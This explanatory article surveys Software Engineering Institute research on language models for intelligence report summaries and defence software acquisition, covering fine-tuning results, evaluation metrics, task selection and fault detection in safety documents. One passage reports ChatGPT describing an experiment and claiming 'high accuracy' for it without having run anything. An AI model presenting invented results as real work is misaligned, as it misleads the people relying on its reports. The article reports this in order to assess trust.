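# Software Engineering Institute studies of large language models for national security and software acquisition

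## What is the Software Engineering Institute, and why does it study language models?

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It opened in 1984, and its sponsor is the US Department of Defense (DoD), which some recent official documents call the Department of War. Its staff work on software engineering, cybersecurity and the engineering of AI systems. Since 2023 they have also studied large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text or code in answer to a request. Most of that work is meant for either intelligence analysts who want help with sensitive reports or officials who buy software for the military and have to check that it meets the rules.

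### Status, funding and independence

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). *About the SEI* defines FFRDCs as nonprofit public-private partnerships that do research for the US government, and counts ten sponsored by the Department of Defense. The department funds the SEI, and Carnegie Mellon University runs it.

The DoD renewed the arrangement for five years in June 2025, according to PR Newswire's *U.S. Government Renews Mission for CMU's Software Engineering Institute* (2025). The contract is worth $1.5 billion and had no competing bidders, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence* reported. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense* gives the previous term's ceiling as $2.7 billion. These sums cover all of the institute's work, of which language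 models are only a part.

On its *Work with Us* page, the Software Engineering Institute describes its research as objective and independent, and its dealings with customers as free from conflict of interest. This is easiest to believe about commercial interests, because the SEI has no language model of its own to sell. Its independence from the DoD is harder to establish. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sponsors the SEI, and the current under secretary, Emil Michael, is a leading promoter of generative AI in the military. Describing the launch of the department's own AI service in June 2026, he told an audience that "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that" (DefenseScoop, 2026). A finding that LLMs do badly at some military task may therefore be awkward for his office. There is no public evidence that this has changed a result, but readers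 outside government see only the part of the SEI's work that is cleared for public release.

### What software acquisition involves

Software acquisition is the government's process for specifying, contracting for, reviewing, testing and accepting software. Much of this work is reading. A programme office, the team of officials responsible for buying one system, checks a contractor's requirements, design and test documents against DoD standards.

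*Accelerating Software Acquisition Using Generative AI for Regulatory Compliance* (Robert, Olea and colleagues, 2025) describes a software safety review that uses four layers of documents. The top layer contains policies, standards and guidance. The second lists the safety requirements that apply to the system under review, and the third breaks those down into requirements for each module or component. The last layer contains the evidence, such as test results and analyses, that the office compares with the detailed requirements.

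Suppose a standard requires an aircraft's software to reach a safe state whenever it loses a sensor. The contractor's requirements for a drone include landing safely after losing the satellite navigation signal. The detailed requirements give the navigation module two seconds to raise an alarm, but the test report records an alarm after three seconds, or covers only one of the drone's two receivers. Each document can look sound on its own, so the fault appears only when somebody reads them side by side. SEI researchers call such faults document incompleteness, inconsistencies and discrepancies (DIID).

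The volume makes this hard. A single programme may have to follow DoD-wide policies, those of its own service, rules for its type of vehicle and industry standards, and these do not always agree. Work on different releases also overlaps. Robert and colleagues describe a programme with one release in testing, the next in design and a third still at the requirements stage, while other systems that must work with it follow their own schedules.

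AI can be part of a product or part of the process of buying it. A radar may use machine learning to pick out targets even if officials bought it by conventional means. Officials may also use AI to find the regulations that apply when they buy a GPS-guided munition that contains no AI. The SEI's acquisition studies mostly concern the buying process. If an LLM misses a contradiction during that process, a faulty requirement may reach the people who build a weapon.

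### Why the institute turned to language models

In 2021 the SEI published a national research agenda for software engineering that included AI-assisted development. Parts of it became urgent when capable LLMs became publicly available soon afterwards. On 20 and 21 June 2023 the institute and a federal interagency working group held a workshop at the National Science Foundation for about 70 people from government, laboratories and companies. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on networking and information technology, published the workshop report, *U.S. Leadership in Software Engineering & AI Engineering*, in 2024.

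The participants settled on five themes. AI was changing every phase of software development. Generative AI could resemble human intelligence, yet people had no good way to decide how far to trust its output. The discipline of software engineering needed a new definition, and its teaching had to change to match. Because tools let almost anyone write programs, the whole workforce needed AI literacy. LLMs could hide the trade-offs engineers make between a system's functions and its safety and security.

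Trust and hidden trade-offs are most relevant to acquisition, where an official accepts responsibility for software that somebody else wrote. Participants worried that quickly generated code would leave later engineers with a lot of poor work to repair. Speakers on security missions also considered existing cybersecurity frameworks inadequate for AI. These are expert opinions, and the workshop ran no tests. Newer systems have long since overtaken its reference points, GPT-4 and the early GitHub Copilot coding assistant, but the question of how much to trust an output remains.

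### Terms used in the studies

A *prompt* is the text a user gives an LLM, including the question and any instructions or documents. A *hallucination* is output that reads as fact but has no basis in the source or reality. In a safety review, it might be a reference to a paragraph that the standard does not contain.

Two common ways to fit a general model to specialised work are *fine-tuning* and *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Fine-tuning alters the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. RAG leaves the model unchanged and uses software to search a document store for relevant passages, which it adds to the prompt with the question. When a policy changes, a team using RAG can replace the document, whereas a fine-tuned model may need more training. RAG also lets a reviewer look at the passages behind an answer, although the search can miss the right passage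 and the model can misread what it receives.

An *on-premises model* runs on an organisation's own computers, so data does not leave the organisation. This usually means using a smaller model. Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) worked under this constraint at the SEI in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Report Summarization*, using one or two graphics processors for most of their experiments. They used public documents from the US National Archives as a stand-in for sensitive reports, and fine-tuned Llama 7B, a small model from 2023, on 6,263 of them. The original and fine-tuned models then each summarised 1,566 other documents from the collection.

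Many of the summaries were garbage, such as fragments of computer code, but fine-tuning cut their share from about 36% to 15%. Among the remaining summaries, the original model did slightly better. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged about 0.89 for covering the same topics as the source, against 0.83 for the fine-tuned model. It also scored higher on a separate measure of factual consistency, 0.49 to 0.46.

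In the same experiment, the researchers wrote simple rules to flag garbage summaries automatically, such as any that contained the word "summary" three times. They then read 100 summaries themselves and judged 39 to be garbage. The rules caught 32 of those and missed seven. A real problem that a tool misses is called a *false negative*. The rules also flagged five valid summaries, and a valid item that a tool flags is called a *false positive*.

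*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real problems:

32 / (32 + 5) = 86%

*Recall* is the share of real problems that the tool flags:

32 / (32 + 7) = 82%

Precision depends heavily on how common the problems are. Garbage made up 39% of this sample. If the same rules, with the same error rates, were applied to 1,000 items of which only ten were bad, they would catch about eight and wrongly flag about 81, and precision would fall to roughly 9%. Serious faults in a contractor's documents may well be rare, so a test set full of planted errors can overstate how precise a tool would be on real documents. For safety work, low recall is more dangerous than low precision, because nobody goes back to check what the tool did not flag.

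### Why public chatbots will not do

A public online model runs on its owner's servers, so the owner receives whatever a user puts in the prompt and may store it or use it in training. This rules out classified information, which the DoD keeps on separate networks, including SIPR for secret and JWICS for top secret. A larger body of material is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government must still protect. A contractor's design documents and test reports can easily be CUI, so an official who pastes one into a public chatbot may break the rules.

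The DoD rates cloud services by "Impact Level". Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) explains that Level 5 is the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data. A commercial model can reach this level, but the process can take months. Work on a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information (CUI) began in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), and the Department of War announced the accredited product, ChatGPT Mil, on 31 August. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reported that OpenAI committed to keeping the data inside the government environment and not training its public models on it.

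Officials had few such services when the SEI did its early studies, which is one reason the studies focus so much on models that an agency can run itself. That reason has weakened. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the DoD was using commercial models on classified systems too. The same article gives a newer reason to keep alternatives available. The department had relied on Anthropic as its only supplier for classified work, and had to move that work elsewhere after a dispute with the company over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

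### The main studies, 2023 to 2026

In the list below, a prototype is a working system that its builders made to learn from, an experiment is a study that produced measurements, and guidance is advice that may or may not rest on measurements.

- **2023, prototype:** the Mayflower Project, an LLM system for the US intelligence community.
- **2023, guidance:** advice on choosing software engineering and acquisition tasks for an LLM.
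- **2024, guidance:** the report of the June 2023 workshop on software and AI engineering.
- **2024, guidance:** a paper with OpenAI on how to test the cybersecurity skills of LLMs.
- **June 2024, guidance:** *The Future of Software Engineering & Acquisition with Generative AI*, an article in the journal *CrossTalk*.
- **2024, experiment:** LLMs judging whether warnings from code-checking tools point to real flaws.
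- **May 2025, experiment:** work by Robert and colleagues on finding DIID in acquisition documents.
- **2025, revised April 2026, experiment:** fine-tuning for report summaries, by Rallapalli and colleagues.

### Generative AI in the DoD in late 2026

Generative AI is now an everyday tool in the department. GenAI.mil, its department-wide service, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. It passed one million users within two months (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and about half a million did so nearly every day, according to a senior official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper 2026). Other counts differ. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) gives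 a higher figure from the same week, and in June Michael had put daily use at 1.5 million. It is also hard to tell from these counts how well the service works. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. Use in software and acquisition is growing as well. OpenAI lists reviewing procurement and contracting material as one purpose of its military version, and DoD procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Oversight has lagged. As of February, the office responsible for the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's AI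 deployments, recently became the Super Intelligence Office under a presidential order on terminology. Its head said that existing programmes would continue without interruption, according to a November report (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

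## Can an intelligence agency run and trust its own language model?

Since at least 2023, an intelligence agency has been able to run a language model on its own computers fairly cheaply. It is harder to determine whether its analysts can trust what the model writes, and the SEI has measured this on only one task, summarising reports.

### The Mayflower Project

At the White House's request, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, began to explore uses for LLMs. As part of that effort it sponsored the Mayflower Project at the SEI from May to September 2023. The Software Engineering Institute's *Using Large Language Models in the National Security Realm* (2024), a podcast about the project, lists three questions that the team tried to answer:

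- How might the intelligence community set up a basic LLM that stands alone?
- How might it customise LLMs for particular intelligence tasks?
- How might it judge whether LLMs are trustworthy across those tasks?

A stand-alone model keeps documents inside the agency, but the agency's staff have to buy the hardware, install newer versions and notice when something goes wrong.

How far an agency can trust an LLM depends on the task. An analyst who uses one to search for reports can open each result and check whether it is relevant, but an analyst who reads only a summary of a forty-page report cannot tell what the model left out or made up. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) counts hallucination among the main risks, and an invented detail may reach a senior official who never sees the original report. The CIA's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, told reporters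 in May 2024 that analysts must know "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". According to Fortune (2024), the CIA was then trying all the major models without committing to one, partly because the leading model kept changing.

### Data, scale and assessment

Shannon Gallagher, an AI engineering team lead at the SEI, presented Mayflower's findings in the podcast. Two months later, she and eleven colleagues presented a short paper on the same kind of work, *Assessing LLMs for High Stakes Applications* (2024). They took intelligence reporting as their test case, concluded that the LLMs of the time were not secure or reliable enough for it, and described three groups of challenges.

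The first group was unverified data and data leakage. Nobody has checked most of the text that an LLM learns from, so the model may repeat falsehoods. Leakage can mean that a model trained on secret reports reproduces a passage for someone without clearance to read it. It can also mean that the test documents were already in the training data, which makes the model look better than it is.

Scale was another obstacle, because fine-tuning a model and running it for many users at once both require expensive hardware. The remaining challenges were reproducibility and assessment. An LLM can answer the same question differently on different days, and researchers had no settled way to grade the answers.

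Gallagher and colleagues wanted researchers to work on tests and metrics first, because better metrics would show how to improve the models. That order makes sense because an agency that cannot measure quality cannot tell whether its fine-tuning has helped. But the military did not wait for that work, and by November 2024 officials were trying out Defense Llama on classified networks for tasks such as combat planning, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). Scale AI had made Defense Llama by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.

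### Fine-tuning on government records

The fine-tuning study by Rallapalli and colleagues, described earlier, shows how much the choice of metric matters. Eight of its nine authors also worked on Gallagher's paper. The team downloaded text records from the US National Archives, which had opened them to automated queries only in 2023, after Llama's training, so the model had probably never seen them. Many of the records existed only as scans, and the software that converts scans to text makes mistakes, so the team kept only files in which more than 70% of the characters were letters or digits and more than 70% of the words were in a dictionary.

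The researchers then trained Llama 7B to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in the archive documents. They call this *knowledge fine-tuning*. It needs no example summaries, so it suits an agency with a large archive and nobody to write thousands of summaries for training. To save memory, they left the model's original seven billion parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones. Training took about five hours on two Nvidia A100 graphics cards.

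The drop in garbage summaries from about 36% to 15% rests on the team's automatic rules. The researchers' check of those rules on 100 of the original model's summaries gave these results:

| | Rules flagged it | Rules passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers judged it garbage | 32 | 7 |
| Readers judged it valid | 5 | 56 |

These are the counts behind the precision and recall worked out earlier. They also make it possible to correct the headline figures. The rules caught 82% of the garbage and wrongly flagged 8% of the valid summaries (5 out of 61). If *g* is the true share of garbage, then:

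share flagged = 0.82 × *g* + 0.08 × (1 − *g*)

The estimated share of garbage, *g*, is about 38% for the original model, which had 36% of its output flagged, and about 9% for the fine-tuned model, which had 15% flagged. On this estimate, fine-tuning removed more garbage than the published figures suggest, because about half of what the rules flagged in the fine-tuned model's output was valid. The estimate assumes that the rules work equally well on both models, but the team checked them only on the original one. The researchers wrote the rules after looking at examples of bad output, such as a summary about installing Adobe Reader, so the rules could miss any new kinds of garbage that fine-tuning produced.

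### Scoring a summary when there is no model answer

The archive documents had no reference summaries, so the researchers could compare the model's output only with the documents themselves. They used two automatic scores.

*Topic similarity* measures whether a summary covers the same subjects as its source. A statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation looks for words that tend to occur together and groups them into a fixed number of topics, in this case eight. One topic contained words such as "attorney", "justice" and "crime", and another "market", "agricultural" and "food". The method then describes each text as a list of eight proportions. Finally, the researchers compared the article's list, *a*, with the summary's list, *s*:

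TS = (*a* · *s*) / (|*a*| × |*s*|)

The top line multiplies the two proportions for each topic and adds the results. The bottom line adjusts for the size of the lists, so two identical mixtures score 1.

One archive document was about 49% justice and 41% farm markets, with 1.55% for each of the other six topics. Suppose a summary covered only the justice half, so that its list was 89% justice and 1.55% for everything else. Its score would be:

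TS = 0.448 / (0.645 × 0.892) = 0.78

A summary that ignored nearly half of the document would therefore score only a little below the fine-tuned model's average of 0.83 for valid summaries. The score also doesn't measure factual accuracy. If the document reports that the Attorney General won a case and the summary reports a loss, the score hardly changes because both are still about justice.

*AlignScore* is meant to catch that kind of error with a separate model trained to judge whether one piece of text supports another. The program cuts the long article into chunks, compares each chunk with the summary, and averages the best matches. Using the best matches makes sense because a true statement may be supported by only one paragraph of the article.

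In practice, AlignScore did not reliably distinguish invalid summaries from valid ones. The original model averaged about 0.49 whether or not the researchers removed the invalid summaries, and even randomly picked summaries of the wrong document averaged 0.36. Topic similarity separated these cases much better. With invalid summaries removed, the original model averaged 0.89, while the random summaries averaged about 0.37.

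The researchers also read 50 valid summaries from the original model and rated each as 0, 1 or 2 for usefulness. The averages were:

| Usefulness rating | Topic similarity | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Topic similarity picks out the useless summaries but barely distinguishes the acceptable ones from the best, whereas AlignScore keeps rising from acceptable to best. Rallapalli and colleagues conclude that evaluators should always use several metrics, and their data support this. However, the sample is small, and they acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. A useful summary can also contain a false statement.

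### Did fine-tuning help?

The fine-tuned model scored higher on topic similarity, 0.78 to 0.69, when all summaries were counted, but the original model scored higher among the valid ones. An agency that can automatically filter out invalid summaries and rerun the model might therefore do as well without fine-tuning.

The comparison of valid summaries is not quite fair to the fine-tuned model, however. The original model produced valid summaries for only about 64% of the documents, and the fine-tuned one for about 85%. If the original model failed mostly on badly scanned documents, its average covers the easier ones, while the fine-tuned model's average also includes some of the hard ones. Comparing the models only on documents for which both produced valid summaries would correct for this, but the paper reports no such test.

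Rallapalli and colleagues cite earlier research that found teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning makes it hallucinate more. The fine-tuned model's slightly lower AlignScore is consistent with that finding but does not confirm it.

A second experiment gave clearer results. The team trained T5 Small, a Google model with only 60 million parameters, on news articles paired with existing summaries. They call this *format fine-tuning*, because the model learns what a finished summary should look like. They graded its summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a generated summary shares with the reference summary, and with several similar measures.

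On a collection with 3,553 training articles, ROUGE-1, a measure of similarity to the reference summaries, rose from 0.36 to 0.45 after half an hour of training on one card. On a collection with 77,567 training articles, it rose from 0.24 to 0.36 after about six hours. Every other similarity measure improved too.

An agency may be better off collecting example summaries than raw documents, but the two experiments can't settle this. They also used different models, documents and scores, so it is unclear which change made the difference. In addition, ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so "The minister did not resign" would score well against "The minister did resign" despite meaning the opposite.

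The news experiment also exposed a weakness in topic similarity. An agency that chose its summariser by this score alone would prefer a very small model, the fine-tuned T5, to professional editors. In the larger collection, T5's summaries averaged 0.60 for similarity to their articles, while the reference summaries by newsroom authors and editors averaged only 0.48. Editors often write summaries to attract readers, which may explain the low figure.

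### What newer models change

Much of this evidence comes from models that nobody would choose now. Llama 7B was trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, which probably explains some of its stranger output, such as a "summary" that consisted largely of directions for writing a summary. Current models rarely fail this way, so filtering out unusable output matters much less than it did.

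Document length is also less of a problem now. Memory limits led the SEI team to give Llama only the first 5,000 characters of each archive document, or about two pages, so a finding on page 30 could not appear in the summary. Current models can take in whole reports, although the SEI's results cannot show how reliably they use the later pages.

Hardware remains a constraint for agencies that want to run everything themselves. *Privacy vs Power*, by the secure software research company Galois, puts the memory needed for a large open model at about 400 gigabytes. A single A100 card has 80, so an agency would need at least five just to load the model. Galois expects users who need privacy to keep relying on smaller models while hardware is expensive.

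Many defence users no longer have to build anything. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, published an account of GenAI.mil by a former director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, one of the companies behind the service. GenAI.mil opened 54 days after the launch order. The author also says staff finished work in minutes that used to take days or weeks, but a supplier's former employee is not a neutral source, and finishing faster doesn't show that the work is accurate.

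### Checking a summary against the rules for analysts

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for US intelligence analysts' reports. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* is a research question from an Air Force intelligence office. It asks how to verify that an LLM's summaries meet three of those standards: objectivity, independence from political considerations, and traceability to sources. The office considers LLMs with retrieval too useful to ignore, but it warns that they can invent sources and give different outputs for identical inputs, and says nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved that way.

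None of the SEI's metrics directly measures any of these standards. AlignScore comes closest to traceability because it measures how well the source supports a summary, but it gives an average, which can still be high when 19 sentences are fully supported and the twentieth is invented. Analysts need to know which sentence is invented. A system that attaches a source passage to every sentence would let them check, provided they read the passages.

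Objectivity is harder to test, because a summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose two sources report that a missile test failed and a third reports that it succeeded. The summary "Sources report that the test failed" has support in the documents but leaves out the disagreement. A checker has to read the originals to catch the omission.

A second LLM may be an unreliable checker. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared ways of grading short summaries written for business use, and found that LLMs wrote them well but graded them unreliably, marking far too many errors or far too few. Simple word overlap often did better than more complex methods. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement, which leaves about 60% of the variation in those judgements unexplained. Newer models may be better graders, but an agency would have to show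 this on its own kind of reports.

A later version of the Air Force question, also from Air University, cites a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, who tested how reliable LLMs such as ChatGPT are on national security material. The models matched human assessments in 60% and 53% of cases. The human assessments may be wrong, and these models too are out of date, but the figures are still a reason not to assume that a fluent model will judge as an analyst would.

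Human checking works, but it requires a larger sample than the SEI used. If reviewers read 50 summaries and find no invented facts, up to about 6% of the model's summaries could still contain them, using the usual 95% confidence limit (roughly 3 divided by the number checked). To lower that limit to 1%, reviewers would need to check about 300 summaries and find no invented facts. They would also have to repeat the check whenever the agency changed its model, which now happens often.

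IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, describes in *BENGAL* its programme to find and reduce such vulnerabilities in LLMs. The intended uses include rapid summaries of multilingual material. The tools are also taking on more of the analyst's job. In April 2026 Carnegie Mellon University described a prototype for intelligence analysis that Major Gabrielle Nesburg built with help from SEI staff, in close contact with military intelligence users. It uses AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. In such a system one step's output can become the next step's source, so a reviewer who traces a claim back only one step may find it supported by something the AI made up.

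## Which software acquisition tasks suit a language model?

A language model is best suited to acquisition tasks where its mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm, such as drafting a questionnaire for industry. Checking a weapon's safety documents does not meet those conditions. The SEI has published advice on telling suitable tasks from unsuitable ones. It has also begun to test models on safety documents, where manual review is slow and error-prone.

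### Choosing a task

In 2023 Stephany Bellomo and four SEI colleagues published *Assessing Opportunities for LLMs in Software Engineering and Acquisition*, a white paper for technical leads and programme managers. According to OODA Loop's *Assessing LLM Opportunities and “Highly Consequential” LLM Use Cases*, they sorted example scenarios into common types. They then listed the usual concerns about LLMs, suggested ways to reduce each one, and worked through two examples. A manager can follow the same steps by describing who will use the output and for what, listing what could go wrong, and deciding whether the available precautions are good enough.

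The SEI has written several dozen scenarios, many of which state what the user expects. In one, a contract specialist wants a draft request for information, which asks companies what they could offer, and expects at least 75% of it to be usable. In another, a chief technology officer wants a summary of the digital engineering tools used across the organisation and expects it to be at least 90% correct. The first task is safer despite its lower target, because the specialist knows what the request should ask and will rewrite the draft anyway. The technology officer is reading to learn something new and can't tell which parts of the summary are wrong.

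In 2024 SEI researchers reduced the choice to two questions. How much time and effort does a user need to recognise an incorrect result? What happens if the user acts on it? They advised organisations to begin where both answers are small. Here is how four of the SEI's acquisition scenarios might come out, although the answers will vary between programmes:

| Task | Effort to spot a mistake | Harm if nobody spots it |
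|---|---|---|
| Draft a request for information | Low: the specialist knows what it should ask | Low: companies ask for clarification |
| Summarise regulations before a review | Medium: the reader has to open the regulations | Medium: the office may overlook a rule |
| Compare competing proposals | High: the figures are spread across long documents | High: the wrong bidder may win |
| Check delivered code for required design patterns | High: somebody has to read the code | High: a poor design may enter service |

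Managers should check whether they can lawfully share a document with a model before they consider the model's accuracy, because even an excellent model is no use otherwise. The SEI suggested running a model on a trusted network and accepting that it might be less capable than the best online ones. To improve accuracy, it suggested models trained on material from the field, but these need plenty of good training data, and somebody still has to check how they behave.

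The SEI also advises users to ask whether an output is correct and whether anything is missing. Omissions take longer to find because the user has to read the whole source, which a summary is supposed to make unnecessary.

### A worked example: comparing bids

Suppose a chief engineer has five proposals and wants an LLM to compare their costs and schedules, using formulas from earlier reviews. The proposals contain confidential prices, so the engineer needs either a model running on the programme's own computers or a service accredited for that kind of data.

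If the comparison uses 40 figures from each of the five bids, the engineer has 200 figures to check. If each figure has a page reference and takes a minute to check, the work takes a little over three hours. Without page references, the engineer has to search five long documents and might as well do the whole job by hand. A spreadsheet can apply the formulas, so the LLM doesn't need to do any arithmetic.

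Omissions remain a problem. A fixed list of 40 items will show an empty cell when the model fails to find a price, but it won't reveal an unusual charge that one bidder put in an appendix, so the engineer still has to read the bids for special conditions. On this analysis, an LLM can reasonably be used to collect the figures but is poorly suited to choosing the winner.

### What the 2023 case studies found

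The SEI had some practical experience behind its advice. Walsh, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating the Practical Utility and Limitations of ChatGPT Through Case Studies*, used the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT for four jobs: building a simple detector of network intrusions, planning an eight-hour course, reviewing research on AI safety, and exploring future training technologies. They concluded that ChatGPT improved the products and sped up the work, but knowledgeable people had to break each job into smaller steps and verify the results. The evidence consists of transcripts and the researchers' comments on them, so the reported gains in speed and quality are only the researchers' judgements.

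The transcripts show that mistakes in code can be easier to catch than mistakes in prose. ChatGPT's first script for the intrusion detector produced an error message. The user pasted the message into the chat, and ChatGPT identified the cause and corrected the script. No error message appeared when ChatGPT invented a result for the course material. The user had requested a case study on phishing, and ChatGPT described a dataset of web addresses and reported that a model had sorted them "with high accuracy", although it had run no such experiment. An invented result may be acceptable in a classroom exercise, but it would be serious in a contractor's test evidence. Acquisition documents are more like the course material than the script, because a wrong paragraph doesn't produce an error message.

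For the literature review, Walsh and colleagues warned that ChatGPT might cite papers that do not exist. They recommended giving it the full text of a paper instead of relying on what it had learned in training. Some of their other complaints are out of date, because current systems can run code and find recent papers, which GPT-3.5 could not do.

Better tools may not help a programme office much if it keeps working as before. The Software Engineering Institute (2024), announcing a webcast in January 2024, pointed to research on AI coding assistants in which gains also depended on reorganising the work and on expert judgement. If an office adds an LLM check but leaves the rest of its review unchanged, the check may give staff more to read without improving the review.

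### Three kinds of fault

Robert and colleagues chose a much harder task than drafting. They wanted an LLM to compare a programme's documents with the rules and find the faults they call DIID. As evidence that these faults have real consequences, they cite a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The report found that several weapons programmes had failed to carry out or report cybersecurity tests required by DoD policy.

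They define the three types as follows:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | Important content is missing | A test report covers functional and integration tests but no safety tests |
| Inconsistency | Terms or structure vary in a confusing way, or content contradicts itself | "Resiliency" refers to cybersecurity in one document and to safe behaviour after a fault in another |
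| Discrepancy | Two statements directly conflict | The requirements allow 5 milliseconds for processing, but the design allows 50 |

The discrepancy is the easiest of the three to recognise once the two sentences are side by side. A tenfold delay could exceed a real-time limit in a weapon, and a reviewer can see the conflict without any other document. Incompleteness is harder to establish, because the missing safety tests may be in a separate report, in which case a model that sees only one report will raise a false alarm. Inconsistency requires judgement because, as Robert and colleagues accept, varied wording can be harmless in context.

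The amount of checking grows quickly with the number of documents. In their slides, Robert and colleagues distinguish comparing one policy with one programme document from comparing many with many. Ten policies and 20 programme documents make 200 pairs. If reviewers also look for conflicts among the policies and among the programme documents, the total rises to 435 pairs.

### How the test works

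The researchers' test follows these steps:

1. They choose a public standard, such as MIL-STD-882E, the DoD standard for system safety.
2. They write short statements of the kind found in requirements, designs and test reports. Some contain a fault when compared with the standard, but most do not. People check that each example is realistic and correctly labelled.
3. They write a prompt that defines the three types of DIID and, where necessary, explains how the documents are related.
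4. They give the material to an online or locally hosted model. The local models need RAG to handle large sets of documents, while some online models can take in several documents directly.
5. They compare the model's answers with the human labels. In a real review, an expert would then decide whether each reported fault matters and what to do about it.

At the time of the paper, the set had more than 100 statements to compare with DoD and NASA software safety standards. The models included ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and locally hosted ones. For the local models, Robert and colleagues name only Ollama, a program for running models, so another team could not repeat that part of the test from the paper alone.

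Having mostly sound statements is a strength because it gives the models many chances to raise a false alarm, but it leaves fewer faults for measuring recall. If 30 of 100 statements contained faults, split equally among the three types, missing one fault would lower recall for its type by ten percentage points. The set also did not yet cover every kind of discrepancy. Short statements avoid much of the difficulty of real reviews, where two conflicting sentences may be hundreds of pages apart.

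### What the researchers observed

The paper contains observations but no accuracy figures. When the prompt left out the definitions of DIID, the answers varied widely, and users had to read them several times to tell whether they matched the three types. In early internal tests, some LLMs detected subtle problems that simple scripts would miss, such as mismatched units or thresholds, but others did poorly unless the problem was obvious.

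Robert and colleagues conclude that LLMs improved accuracy and efficiency over traditional methods. They do not report precision, recall or review times, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was or which model produced it. Newer models have replaced the two named online models, so a new test would be more useful than the missing figures.

Two design choices look sound however accurate the tool is. The researchers want it to quote or cite the conflicting passages so a reviewer can check a reported fault quickly. They also left out automatic corrections, which they consider riskier. For example, if a tool changed the 50 milliseconds in the design document to 5, the documents would agree but the software would be as slow as before.

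Acquisition staff and engineers also told the researchers that a system's documents may have few inconsistencies with one another but many with its code. Robert and colleagues agree that the checks must eventually extend to code, though they often see programmes review only the documents. If a tool checked only the documents and found no faults, that would therefore be weak evidence that the software itself complies.

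The tool could also record which part of a design or test report addresses each requirement. If 180 of 200 requirements had a matching passage, the office would know which 20 to ask the contractor about. It would still have to read the 180 passages, because a passage can mention a requirement without showing that the software meets it. If the records show that the tool keeps flagging the same paragraph of a policy across several programmes, that paragraph may be badly written and need revising.

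### Missed faults and false alarms

Robert and colleagues would rather have an LLM miss a minor issue than invent a problem and waste a team's time. Yet they expect their tool to find more of the real faults than a typical manual review (higher recall) and, at first, to raise more false alarms (lower precision). That expectation is consistent with their preference only if the tool can tell minor faults from serious ones, but they leave that judgement to people and write that finding every potential issue is a necessary first step.

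In a safety review, missing a serious fault usually does more harm than raising a false alarm. For example, suppose a set of documents contains ten serious faults. On a cautious setting, the tool flags ten items and finds six of the faults. On a more sensitive setting, it flags 60 items and finds nine. The sensitive setting raises 47 more false alarms, which take nearly 12 hours to dismiss at 15 minutes each, or about four hours for each extra fault found. That time is worth spending if the fault would otherwise be discovered in a flight test.

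The same reasoning gives a rule for when to flag an item:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *M* is the loss from missing it, and *F* is the loss from a false alarm. If a missed timing fault leads to 200 hours of rework and a false alarm takes 15 minutes, the tool should flag anything with more than about a 0.12% chance of being real. For a formatting error that would take 15 minutes to fix later, the threshold is 50%. One threshold cannot suit both, so a programme could ask for a long list of possible safety faults and a short list of other faults.

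The rule has a practical limit, because reviewers who have dismissed 50 false alarms may also dismiss the next real fault. An LLM's own estimate of *p* may be unreliable too, so the office would need to set the thresholds by testing the tool on old documents with known faults.

Recall is hard to measure on new documents because nobody knows the total number of faults. Robert and colleagues plan to compare the faults that people find with those the tool finds, and the overlap allows a rough estimate of the total. If the reviewers find 20, the tool finds 15 and ten appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. This assumes that a fault missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other. If some faults are hard for both to find, more than five remain.

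The researchers also promised to release a dataset of document pairs with known faults, and said they were running studies in which experienced acquisition staff used the tool on real tasks. The SEI does not appear to have published results from the dataset or the studies. The expected savings in time and effort are still based on discussions with people who do this work.

### Other advice, and buying a model

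In *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a National Academies committee acknowledged the importance of AI in software engineering but chose not to recommend how to use it. The SEI's guidance offers more help to an official choosing a task. Still, the committee's restraint suits the evidence, because the SEI has published no accuracy figures for detecting DIID.

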